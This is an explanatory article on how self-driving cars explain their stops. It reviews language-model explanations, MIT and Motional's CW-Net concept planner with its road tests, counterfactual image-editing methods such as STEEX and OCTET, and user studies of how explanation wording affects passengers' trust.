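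In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) had already found the same pattern with a related model, LLaVA, which answered ordinary questions about five still pictures correctly but misleading ones wrongly. They argue that passengers should be able to follow up on an earlier answer or test the system with a trick question. A passenger with impaired sight might ask in good faith about a left turn while the car is turning right. The system should then correct the mistake instead of inventing a reason for the left turn.

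Misleading questions are a useful test because a model that accepts a question's assumptions can still do well on ordinary questions. Someone who asks "Why has the car stopped?" has already told the model that the car has stopped. Sets of six and five hand-picked scenes are too small to show how often these models fail, but they show that correct answers to ordinary questions are not enough to judge a model by.

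Answering both kinds of question correctly would still not show that a model's explanation was faithful. Neither model was driving the car or had access to whatever controlled it, so each could at best make a good guess, as a bystander might.

Follow-up questions have a similar limit even when the model answering them also drives the car. Suppose a car reports that it stopped for a pedestrian, and a passenger asks whether it would have kept going if the road had been empty. The model can infer "yes" from its previous answer without any record of what caused the stop. If the reason it gave was wrong, it could still answer several more questions consistently with that reason. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) make the general point that it remains unclear whether a language model's output is faithful to the reasoning it gives.

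Contradictory answers from a model are more informative than consistent ones, because at least one of them must be wrong. Confirming consistent answers requires removing the pedestrian from the images and checking whether the car still stops.

### What words can add

Despite these problems, language can express things that a plain object list leaves out. A list may give the positions of twelve cones without recording that together they close a lane. A sentence can state this and connect it to an action, as in Alpamayo's "Resume speed since the toll gate signal turns green". If each Waymo that drove between cones into a construction zone had produced a faithful sentence, outsiders could have learned whether the system had recognised the closure.

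Words also let passengers ask about a specific worry, such as whether the car has detected a cyclist they noticed, instead of searching a crowded display. That question is easier to answer faithfully than "Why did you brake?", because the software can check its list of detected objects without working out what caused the braking.

A model can produce the words quickly. Commit2Drive took about 36 milliseconds to output its decision on the graphics card that Zhang and colleagues used, and a car at 30 mph travels about half a metre meanwhile. A longer chain of reasoning would take more time.

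Atakishiyev and colleagues also suggest keeping a log of actions and explanations to help investigators when a driverless car hits someone and nobody sees it. Such a log would be risky as the main evidence. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB had the software's own labels and predicted paths, which are more reliable. Explanations from a model like MindDrive would have described a steady speed when the plan was to accelerate.

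A car could store its stated decision and its plan and compare them as it drives. Zhang and colleagues note that their fixed rule could detect mismatches between the two at run time, although they did not use it this way in their tests. The car could then withhold "slowing down" from its display whenever it was planning to accelerate. The check would still allow "slowing down for a pedestrian" when the car was braking for a shadow, because it does not test the stated reason.

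## A test car that stopped beside a cone, and the driver who guessed the wrong cause

If a planner can choose a path without using its explanation, the explanation may have nothing to do with the choice. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built a planner, the *Concept-Wrapper Network* (CW-Net), that has to use its explanation. It chooses a path based on named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and a screen in the car shows the driver how active each concept is. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, describes the design. Nature published a revised version on 2 September 2026, with different studies of how well people understand the car.

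The team tested CW-Net in a Motional car on private ground, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel and an engineer and a researcher on board. In three situations the driver was wrong about why the car had stopped, and the screen showed a reason to doubt that explanation.

### How the planner uses concepts

The car's perception module gives the planner a description of the scene that includes the other road users, a map and the route. One part of the planner, the trajectory generator, proposes several candidate paths, written τ₁, τ₂ and so on. Another part summarises the scene as a list of numbers, *h*. An encoder, *E*, then combines *h* with each candidate path, and a final layer, *R*, turns the result into a single score called a reward. The planner chooses the path with the highest reward:

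chosen path = the τᵢ with the highest R(E(h, τᵢ))

Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of expert human driving, so a high reward means the path resembles what a person would do in that scene. The numbers that *E* produces have no names, so an engineer who inspected them after a sudden stop would learn very little.

CW-Net replaces *R* with two new layers. A classifier, *C*, turns the unnamed numbers into one score for each concept, and a new scoring layer, *R′*, calculates the reward from those concept scores alone:

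chosen path = the τᵢ with the highest R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The researchers trained only the new layers and left the rest of the planner unchanged. They trained *C* to match labels on recorded scenes and *R′* to choose the same paths as the original planner. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the number of labelled examples as 130 million.

In an invented example, there are two candidate paths and two concepts, and *R′* simply adds the concept scores.

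| Candidate path | "Close to another vehicle" | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Stop | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The car stops because that path has the higher reward. The screen shows the concept scores for the chosen path as percentages. A standard way to convert a score *x* is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives 95 per cent for "close to another vehicle" and 73 per cent for "approaching stopped vehicle".

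The concept with the lower percentage decided the car's choice to stop. The other concept, that another vehicle was close, had the same score for both paths, so it made no difference. A driver would probably think it was the main reason the car stopped, and would need the scores for the rejected path as well to see that it wasn't.

In simulated drives, the planner with CW-Net came within 1 per cent of the original on every measure, although forcing a planner to work through a short list of concepts could easily have made it drive worse. Tomov, one of the paper's senior authors, who works at Motional, describes this in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) as a comparison with "top autonomous driving algorithms". In the preprint, the 1 per cent figure compares the same planner with and without CW-Net. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in a public driving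 challenge, but somewhat weaker at pulling away from a standstill.

### The cone

At one place on the test site, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone. The driver thought the cone was the cause, a sensible guess because cones often mark places cars should not go. But the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead.

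Kenny and colleagues removed the cone and repeated the drive. The car stopped in the same place, and the concept's probability rose and fell in much the same way. They lined up the two recordings in time and measured the distance between the curves. The distance was 1.12 for the concept's probability and 1.6 for the car's speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Random events are an easy comparison, because any two stops look more alike than a stop and a stretch of ordinary driving. But the car also stopped at the same spot both times, so a coincidence is unlikely.

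Drivers who blamed shadows for their Teslas' phantom braking couldn't test their explanation this way, because they couldn't remove the shadow and drive past again. The safety driver could have ruled out the cone without any display, but CW-Net gave the driver another cause to consider.

Removing the cone showed that the car did not need one to stop there, but it did not directly show that the concept caused the stop. The evidence for that is the planner's design, the timing of the peak, and the car's tendency in other tests to slow down when this concept's score rose above 50 per cent. Engineers could test it more directly by holding that score down and driving the same stretch again, much as Commit2Drive forced its model's stated decision to a different value, and if the car then kept going, the concept would be the cause.

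It is also unclear why an empty stretch of road activated the concept. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the planner matched the scene to training examples labeled "approaching stopped vehicle", but do not identify the feature that produced the match. Tomov writes that the explanation helped the researchers to "ultimately resolve the car's quirk", but does not describe the repair.

### The parked cars near a pick-up zone

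The car also stopped repeatedly just before a passenger pickup and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. This was another reasonable guess, because robotaxis stop in such places and the planner's input includes a map.

The screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked beside the test car. The driver took over, moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The concept's probability fell and the car drove off. Kenny and colleagues also fitted the relationship between this concept and the car's speed across their tests. They found that the fitted relationship accurately predicted when the car would stop and start in this event.

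This check is weaker than removing the cone. Moving the test car changed its position relative to both the parked cars and the zone, and it gave the planner a fresh start. The simulations had already shown that this planner had some trouble pulling away from a standstill, so a fresh start might have helped by itself. Moving only the parked cars would have separated these possibilities.

The test also used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the scoring of paths. Its concepts show what the classifier can extract from the planner's numbers, but the planner doesn't have to use them. The parked cars are still the better explanation of the stop, but the strongest argument for CW-Net's faithfulness doesn't apply here, because it depends on every choice passing through the concepts.

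### The cyclist

In the third test, the driver approached a cyclist, chose a speed that felt safe and switched on self-driving. The cyclist crossed the road, swayed or stayed still. The car stopped safely every time, and the driver assumed it stopped because it had detected the cyclist.

The probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent throughout these runs. The driver gradually noticed the reading and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds, although nothing had gone wrong.

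The researchers found the cause when they analysed the runs afterwards. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate set of built-in rules overrode the planner and braked the car. MIT News describes this as an emergency procedure that took effect when the car got too close.

The driver was therefore half right. The car had detected the cyclist and stopped for them, but the planner had played no part. A backup that brakes late lowers the speed at which the driver can safely approach. If it applies 0.7 g of braking when the cyclist is 10 metres away, it can stop the car from about 26 mph, but from 30 mph the car would still be going at about 15 mph when it reached the cyclist. A planner that took account of the cyclist could have begun slowing much earlier.

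Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking before the Tempe crash, so nothing compensated for its planner's mistake. Motional's car had a working backup, which protected the cyclist but also meant that anyone judging the car by its behaviour couldn't see the planner's mistake. The more reliable a backup is, the less a driver can learn about the planner from watching the car stop.

The concept display showed only that "close to cyclist" was inactive, which several faults could cause. It did not show that a backup had braked. The preprint's conclusion suggests that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that the training method did not compensate properly for rare scenes. The later analysis points to missing inputs instead, as does the account of the published paper in The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. An engineer who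 acted on the preprint's suggestion might have collected thousands of extra scenes with cyclists and seen little improvement, because the planner still wouldn't have received those inputs.

### How well other people understood the car

One safety driver changing their mind is weak evidence about drivers in general, so the team also ran online studies. The studies in the preprint differ from those in the published paper.

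According to The Rundown, one study in the published paper involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another tested *situational awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next. It compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, using data from 99 people who had passed attention checks. The researchers reported that the concept explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, including during surprising events.

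Predicting what the car will do is close to what a safety driver has to do. Speed and steering are also a fairly demanding baseline, since someone who sees the car slowing can already guess that it may stop. MIT News calls the improvement significant, but neither it nor The Rundown gives its size, so it is hard to judge how much the explanations would help in practice.

The 99-person study used recordings from public roads, where a person was driving, so the concepts on the display could not have caused the car's movements. If participants had to predict those movements, the study shows that the concepts were a useful guide to what a car would do next in such a scene. A good description of the traffic might help in the same way without explaining why a planner made its choice.

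The car drove itself in the tests with the cone, the parked cars and the cyclist, all on private ground. Tomov describes the tests as taking place on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, which could give the impression that CW-Net drove in city traffic.

In the preprint's study, 120 people saw the events from the three road tests and rated how far they agreed with the driver's wrong first guess. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and the other a generic one, so that both had a similar amount to read. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one.

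That is a large difference. The standard deviations were 1.63 for the CW-Net group and 0.89 for the other group, so if the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the CW-Net group would agree with the driver less than a random person from the other group would about 87 per cent of the time. The wider spread in the CW-Net group suggests that the explanation persuaded some people and left others unsure or still in agreement with the driver.

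However, the driver was wrong in all three of the study's situations, so an explanation that made people doubt every guess would have done well even if it taught them nothing about the car. Adding situations where the driver guessed correctly would help to separate understanding from general doubt, because people who understood the car better would agree more with those guesses.

MIT News calls the online studies "larger", which seems to mean larger than the road tests, since the two published studies had 39 and 99 participants. Each had fewer participants than the preprint's 120, but they are better evidence because they tested predictions, not just whether people would abandon a particular wrong answer.

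### What the claim of faithfulness covers

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net's causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The main version guarantees that a change in the scene can alter the planner's choice between a given set of paths only by altering at least one concept score, because *R′* receives nothing else. A language model that explains a stop afterwards offers no such guarantee.

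The guarantee does not cover the concepts' names. When the classifier in the preprint reported a concept, the concept's label was present an average of 23 per cent of the time (its *precision*). It found an average of 77 per cent of the cases where the label was present (its *recall*).

Suppose a concept with those figures applies at 100 of 1,000 moments in a drive. The classifier detects it at 77 of them and misses 23. Those 77 are 23 per cent of all its reports, so it reports the concept about 335 times, and about 258 of those reports are false.

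MIT News writes that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts "accurately in a wide range of settings", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The published version may be more accurate, but The Rundown notes that its validation results still show classification errors. Some of the preprint's errors may also come from incomplete labels, if a scene contained a stopped vehicle that its label didn't record.

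A report can be wrong about the road and still accurately explain the car's decision. No vehicle was stopped beside the cone, so "approaching stopped vehicle" would mislead a passenger who took it as a description of the road. An engineer who took it as a description of the planner would know what to investigate.

### Scores that carry more than their names

A more serious problem for faithfulness is *concept leakage*, in which a concept's score contains information its name does not describe. For example, a score for "close to another vehicle" might also vary with the width of the road. *R′* could then use the score to respond to a narrow road, and the driver would have no way of knowing.

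The preprint's results make leakage fairly likely. The classifier is often wrong about the scene, yet the planner that depends on it drives almost exactly as well as the original. If each score carried only what its name describes, so many errors would probably have made the driving worse. The training may also encourage leakage, because Kenny and colleagues trained *C* and *R′* together to match the labels and to copy the original planner's choices, and a score that includes extra information can help with the copying.

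The conversion to percentages can hide this information. According to the preprint, *R′* receives the raw scores. Suppose the raw score for "close to cyclist" is −5 for one path and −9 for another. Both appear on the screen as less than 1 per cent, but the difference of 4 is twice the difference that decided the stop in the earlier example. So a reading below 1 per cent does not prove that the planner is ignoring cyclists. The missing inputs in Motional's test are much stronger evidence.

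Engineers could look for leakage by giving *R′* only a yes or no for each concept and measuring how much worse the car drives. A large drop in performance would suggest that the planner had been using other information in the scores, although some of the drop could occur because a yes or no doesn't distinguish weak from strong cases of the same concept.

The concept scores also depend on the candidate path, because *E* combines the path with the scene before *C* classifies the result. A path that slows to a stop looks much like an approach to a stopped vehicle, even on an empty road. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" could therefore be high partly because the chosen path involves braking. In that case, a high score would help predict that the car will slow down but explain little about why. Comparing the concept's score across all the candidate paths would help detect this, because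 a score that reflects the scene should stay fairly high for paths that don't brake.

The planner that CW-Net explains also differs from the one the engineers started with. *R′* learned to copy the original's choices, but two planners can choose the same path for different reasons. CW-Net's concepts are part of the decision when it drives the car, but engineers who use it to diagnose a car running the original planner are relying on a close imitation.

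### Causes outside the concept layer

CW-Net explains how the planner chose between the candidate paths. If the trajectory generator never proposes a good path, the concepts can at most explain why the planner chose one bad path over another.

The backup brake also acts outside the concept layer, as the cyclist test showed. The car could show a message such as "emergency braking: planner overruled" whenever the backup takes control. This would not require a neural network, because the car's software already has to track when one system overrides another. With both pieces of information, the driver would have known at once that the planner had not caused the stop.

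Even when the planner is responsible, CW-Net doesn't explain why a concept became active, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest combining it with their earlier design, the prototype-wrapper network, which compared the current situation with particular examples. Beside the cone, a combined system might have shown the recorded scene that the planner treated as most similar. If that scene had a stopped van on a road with the same bend, an engineer could have looked at the bend next.

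### How far the road tests can be generalised

Tomov describes the planner in these tests as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". This made it useful for studying explanations, because a planner that often stops for odd reasons gives researchers plenty to explain. It also makes the tests a poor guide to how often drivers would misunderstand a finished system. Kenny and colleagues chose three notable situations to report. The driver guessed wrong in all three, but a selection like this can't show how often drivers guess right.

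The safety driver also had more help than an ordinary driver would. Someone else in the car was directing the tests, the course was closed, and the driver could repeat the same approach several times. These conditions suit an engineer looking for faults, but a person driving home will usually experience an odd stop once and have no chance to remove the cone.

According to The Rundown, the team describes CW-Net on its project page as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. The team also acknowledges that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. Nobody has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes.

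In the cyclist test, the driver came to notice the low reading over several runs and could then start the next run more slowly. In traffic, the reading would help only if the driver saw and understood it before reaching the cyclist.

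## Explaining a stop to the people in the car

The safety driver in Motional's tests learned that the cone had not caused the stop when the team removed it and repeated the drive. Passengers can't do that, and engineers can do it for only a few scenes. Software can run a similar test on a picture by editing the scene until the model's decision changes, which produces a counterfactual explanation. For a stop, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) frames the question as how the scene would have to change for the car to keep driving.

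If changing a traffic light from red to green changes the car's decision from stop to go, the colour mattered to that decision. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) points out that a saliency map can't show this.

### Searching for a small edit that a person can see

Researchers at Valeo.ai, the AI laboratory of the French car-parts company Valeo, built STEEX and a successor called OCTET to edit street scenes. The user starts with a trained decision model, *M*, and a picture for which its output is, for example, "stop". The target decision, *y*, is then "go". In the basic form of the method, the software looks for a picture *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

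L_decision(M(x), y) + λ × L_dist(x, original)

The first term is large when the model gives "go" a low probability. The second term, weighted by λ, grows as the picture differs more from the original.

In an invented example, λ is 0.1 and the first term is, as in STEEX, the negative natural logarithm of the probability of "go".

| Edit to a scene with a red light | Probability of "go" | First term | Distance | Total |
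|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the road slightly | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.2 | 2.32 |
| Turn the light green | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Turn the light green and remove the parked cars | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Shift every pixel by an invisible amount | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Of the first three edits, turning the light green has the lowest total. Removing the parked cars as well makes "go" a little more likely, but the extra distance adds more to the total than the higher likelihood of "go" takes away. The fourth edit has an even lower total, but it is useless as an explanation because it is an adversarial perturbation, like the one in the worked example of a flip. A person comparing the two pictures would see no difference and learn nothing about the traffic light.

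STEEX and OCTET avoid such edits by searching only among pictures that an image generator, *G*, can produce. The generator turns a list of numbers, *z*, into a realistic street scene. The search changes those numbers instead of the pixels, starting from the list *z₀* that best reproduces the original:

L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ × L_dist(z, z₀)

A small change to *z* tends to alter something visible, such as the colour of a light, because the generator has learned to produce scenes rather than pixel noise.

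This also limits what the methods can explain. If an invisible shift in the pixels makes a model miss a stop sign, the search may still find a realistic edit that brings back the stop, such as a brighter sign. That edit would be a correct finding about the model, but it wouldn't reveal the shift, because the generator can't produce it. The methods are therefore better suited to explaining why a car stopped for a misread shadow than why it made a mistake after someone attacked its camera image.

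### Changing colours and moving cars

STEEX first sorts the pixels of a driving scene into 20 types, such as road, car and tree. It then keeps the outlines fixed and changes only how each type looks. The user can limit the edit to certain types, for instance to ask how the traffic lights should change to switch the model's decision. Jacob and colleagues tested the method on a model that classified single pictures as "move forward" or "stop/slow down".

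STEEX keeps the outlines fixed, so it can't show that a stop depended on where another car was. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes that restriction by describing each scene as 40 "blobs", most of which correspond to one element of the scene. Five numbers give a blob's position, size, proportions and rotation, and a longer list gives its appearance. The search can then move, restyle, add or remove objects. In one example, the model's output was that the car could go left, and OCTET moved the parked cars on the left closer until the output changed. When the search could change only the road, it added a double line instead.

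The two methods also measure distance differently. STEEX adds up the squares of the changes, while OCTET adds up their absolute sizes. Suppose one edit changes a single number by 1 and another changes ten numbers by 0.1 each. With squares, the first edit totals 1 and the second totals 0.1, so the search tends to alter many things slightly. With absolute sizes, both total 1, and the search does best by putting the change where it affects the decision most. A person can interpret an edit to one car more easily than faint edits to ten.

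Even a clean edit shows only one change that would have been enough to flip the decision. Jacob and colleagues note that different light, different road markings, better visibility or an added pedestrian might each do so. Both methods also explained models that classify single pictures rather than planners that control a car. In OCTET's tests, the labels "stop" and "move forward" recorded what the car could do, so both could apply to the same scene. An edit that changes "can move forward" to "cannot" is a good clue to why a car might brake, but a real planner also uses speed and earlier frames.

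### Whether the edits help people predict a model

Researchers often score these methods by how frequently the edit changes the decision. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) compares several on a model that chooses between moving forward and stopping. STEEX changed the decision in 99.5 per cent of cases. The paper's own method, TIME, did so in 81.8 per cent, but it altered most of the picture, which makes it hard to tell what mattered. A high success rate is weak evidence of a good explanation, because a perturbation too small to see could score just as well.

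A better test is whether people who see the edits can predict what the model will do next. Zablocki (2025), who worked on both STEEX and OCTET, gives the results of OCTET's user study in the talk *Explaining vision-based driving models*. The 20 people who saw counterfactual explanations correctly predicted the model's output for new pictures 70 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the 20 who did not see them.

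The model had a flaw that the participants were not told about. Its output for "can turn right" depended on obstacles on both sides of the road, while a person would mainly check the right. Of the 20 people who were given explanations, 13 found the flaw, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

With groups this small, the true share who would find the flaw could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent. The difference from zero is still far too large to be chance, but seven people missed the flaw even when they saw the edits. The comparison group had no explanation, so the study doesn't show that edits work better than a saliency map or a sentence.

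### Later methods

Zablocki's talk also covers GIFT, a successor that turns many separate edits into general statements about a model. GIFT works in four steps:

1. It makes counterfactual edits for a set of pictures.
2. A vision-language model lists what changed in each one.
3. A language model reads the lists and proposes causes, such as dense traffic in the left lane.
4. An image editor adds or removes each proposed cause in other pictures, and the software measures how much the decisions change.

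The last step matters most because it removes causes that only sound right. The language model's proposed causes for "cannot turn right" included a wet road and a bright dashboard. Dense traffic in the left lane passed the test, with an effect of 47 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Everyone who saw GIFT's explanations found the flaw, but a sentence naming the left lane almost gives people the answer. The result still shows that a tested sentence can be easier to use than a series of pictures.

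Two methods from 2025 take different approaches, though neither was demonstrated on a driving decision. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation and Auto-Adaptive Region* (2025) copies regions from a picture with a different label into the original, favouring regions that match in meaning. Zemni and colleagues point out that when a method relies on existing pictures, its edits can only be as small as those pictures allow.

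*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision* (2025) edits a network's internal numbers instead of the picture. The network labelled one scene "driveway" with 69 per cent confidence. Replacing the internal representation of the road with that of a building changed the label to "apartment building", with only 22 per cent confidence. Removing the road without replacing it left the label as "driveway". So if an engineer deletes an object and the decision stays the same, the object may still have played a part, because the result can depend on what replaces it.

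In the closest recent work on models that plan a path, Manalu and colleagues (2026) erased the object named in a model's explanation and checked whether the path changed.

### Purpose, mechanism and counterfactual

A counterfactual can also be a sentence, such as "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would have kept going." *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences like this with two other kinds of explanation. Explanations by purpose give a goal, such as keeping the pedestrians safe, and explanations by mechanism give an earlier event or condition, such as pedestrians waiting at the crossing.

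In the first study, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above and wrote about what a blue car did. The instructions called the blue car a "self-driving car" for half of them and a "car" for the rest. In the second study, 382 other people rated the resulting 986 explanations on five-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into a quality score.

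In one animation, the car turns right and stops for two pedestrians. An explanation that the car acted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe scored 4.8. One describing how the pedestrians and the sharp turn influenced the car scored 4.78, and one describing what would have happened without the pedestrians scored 4.33.

Across all the animations, explanations by purpose scored 0.09 higher than counterfactual ones, and explanations by mechanism scored 0.10 higher. Both differences are reliable but small, whether they are measured in points on the five-point scale or in standard deviations. They don't suggest that people prefer purpose to mechanism.

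The stronger evidence for explaining the car's purpose comes from the raters' judgements of what each explanation contained. In a statistical model with several such features, how much an explanation referred to the car's goals best predicted its quality score. On its own, though, this feature had a correlation of 0.31 with satisfaction, which accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in ratings. That is nearly the same as the correlation of 0.32 for references to the road layout or traffic laws.

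The study's design may also have put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. Gyevnar and colleagues asked people to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, then had others rate the answers as explanations of why it acted as it did. The people who wrote the explanations knew where the car was going but the raters did not, so an explanation that described the car's purpose could give the raters new information.

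Gyevnar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, in which a program judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People found counterfactual explanations of its decisions more satisfying than causal ones. The counterfactuals also helped people predict the program's decisions, probably because "3 units would have been under the limit" comes close to revealing the rule. Few sentences about a street scene could reveal as much about how a car decides to stop.

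Ratings did not depend on whether the writer had been told that the car drove itself. People seem willing to explain a driverless car's behaviour by its goals, as they would a human driver's. But the blue car was an animation without a perception module, so no explanation could be wrong about what the system had registered. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations that refer to a car's goals help people predict its behaviour.

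### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when an explanation is visibly wrong. They showed 232 people simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds, with explanations on the dashboard and in a spoken voice. Each person saw nine scenes three times. The driving was identical each time, and only the explanation changed:

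- **Accurate:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- **Wrong action and reason:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, except in the last row, which gives the share of answers in which people preferred to rely on the car rather than take control.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
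|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Participants' confidence in the driving fell even though the driving was always good, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. The participants' reaction was fairly reasonable, because a passenger who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian can't tell whether the fault is in the software that writes the explanation or in the perception module. A fault in the perception module could affect the driving next time.

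The size of the effect is less certain. Participants watched the same clip three times with different words and knew they had to give ratings, so they would notice the words more than they would in a taxi. They were also under 24 on average and in no danger while watching. Most measures of their general trust in self-driving cars did not change over the session, although they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well afterwards.

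In this study, an explanation counted as "accurate" if it matched the scene, whether or not it was faithful to the car's actual decision process. Kaufman and colleagues therefore measured the negative effects of implausible explanations. An explanation that was plausible but unfaithful could avoid those effects entirely.

### Vague words that hide mistakes

A company could protect passengers' confidence by making explanations too vague to be visibly wrong. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) compared vague and specific explanations in a driving simulator. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual reality headsets took three automated drives of about four to five minutes each.

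On one drive, the spoken explanations called traffic lights "traffic signs", pedestrians "road users" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". The explanations on the other two drives used specific words, but some contained perception errors, such as calling a car a van. These errors appeared in one of the 22 explanations on the second drive and 12 of the 24 on the third. The researchers inserted the errors into the explanations, and the errors never affected the driving.

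| Average on a scale from 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Anxiety was clearly higher on the drive with many errors than on the other two. Participants could press a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and they pressed it 4.9 times on average on that drive, compared with 2.3 times with vague explanations and 1.6 with specific explanations that had few errors. The wish to take over was clearly higher with many errors than with vague explanations, but the other differences in the wish to take over could be due to chance.

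The averages of 4.89 and 4.93 don't support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe, and the direct comparison found no significant difference.

Omeiza and colleagues wanted to study minor errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus, which they thought a passenger might be happier not to know about. But some of the errors were more serious. One explanation described a green light as switched off. A system that really read traffic lights that way would be dangerous, so a passenger who hears that explanation has good reason to become anxious.

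Vague wording removes that evidence. The researchers didn't test vague explanations on a drive with many known errors, but passengers would have heard the same words and experienced the same driving as on a drive with none, so they would have had no basis for rating the two differently. Vague explanations can keep passengers comfortable, but they can't help them match their trust to how well the car perceives the road.

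### A true purpose and a mistaken object

Explanations by purpose have a similar weakness. "The car stopped to avoid a collision" is true whether the car stops for a child or for a projected picture of one. Gyevnar and colleagues think people may like explanations by purpose because purposes stay the same when circumstances change. For example, a driver heading home still wants to get there if the usual road is closed. This is a drawback when explaining an odd stop, because the purpose can be the same whether or not the car has made a mistake.

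In the invented example of braking thresholds, 20 of the 110 stops were false, or 18 per cent. If the car explains every stop with "to avoid a collision", the chance that a given stop is false is still 18 per cent after the passenger hears the explanation. Now suppose the car names the object it detected, so the passenger can look for it, and the passenger sees it after 85 of the 90 real stops but only two of the 20 false ones. Of the 23 stops where the passenger can't see the object, 18 are false, or 78 per cent, compared with two of the 87 where the passenger can, or about 2 per cent.

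One explanation can give both kinds of information. When people explain what someone did, they often combine a goal with a belief. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of someone who goes to the fridge because they want a beer and believe there is one inside. The belief can explain the trip even if it is wrong. The equivalent for a car is "Stopped to avoid an object classified as a pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". This gives the purpose, which people like, and the classification, which they can check against the road. None of these three studies tested such a sentence on stops with a mistaken cause.

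Sometimes the car's purpose is wrong. The Waymos that drove past stopped school buses had detected that they needed to yield, then moved off to get out of the way. "Moving to clear the path for a school bus" would have accurately explained the car's purpose and immediately exposed the fault. A counterfactual picture with the bus removed would have shown only that the bus affected the decision.

An explanation of a stop is useful only if it comes from the part of the system that made the decision, because a driving model's stated decision can differ from the one it carries out.

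### Who needs to know what

People need different things from an explanation depending on their role. A passenger can't control the car, a driver must be ready to take over, an engineer has to repair it, and an investigator has to establish what happened. *Explainability in Automated Driving* draws on observations and interviews with people in instrumented vehicles, and recommends adapting explanations to the user's expertise and the urgency of the situation. The recommendations below follow from the evidence so far, but no study has compared them all.

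| | What to show | When |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The purpose of the stop and the object or rule behind it | Just after the car stops, with more detail on request |
| Supervising driver | What the system has detected, what it is about to do, and when it is unsure | Continuously, and before the driver needs to act |
| Engineer | Scores, rejected paths, overrides, and edits that reverse the decision | After the drive, with the means to run the scene again |
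| Investigator | An unaltered record of detections, predictions, commands and software versions | After the event, from data the car stored at the time |

A passenger mostly needs to know whether a stop was normal and whether to do anything, such as stay in the car or call for help. Surveys of comfort are a poor way to choose the wording. Suppose researchers show people equal numbers of sound and faulty stops and ask after each whether they would rely on the car in the same situation again. These results are invented:

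| | Purpose only | Purpose and detected object |
|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car after a sound stop | 80% | 76% |
| Would rely on the car after a faulty stop | 78% | 30% |
| Average reliance | 79% | 53% |
| Correct judgements | 51% | 73% |

A company that measured only average reliance would choose the first display, even though people using it could hardly tell a sound stop from a faulty one. A good test would also show people new scenes and ask them to predict whether the car will stop. Some scenes should contain things that people see easily but the car does not, because people tend to assume the car can read any sign they can.

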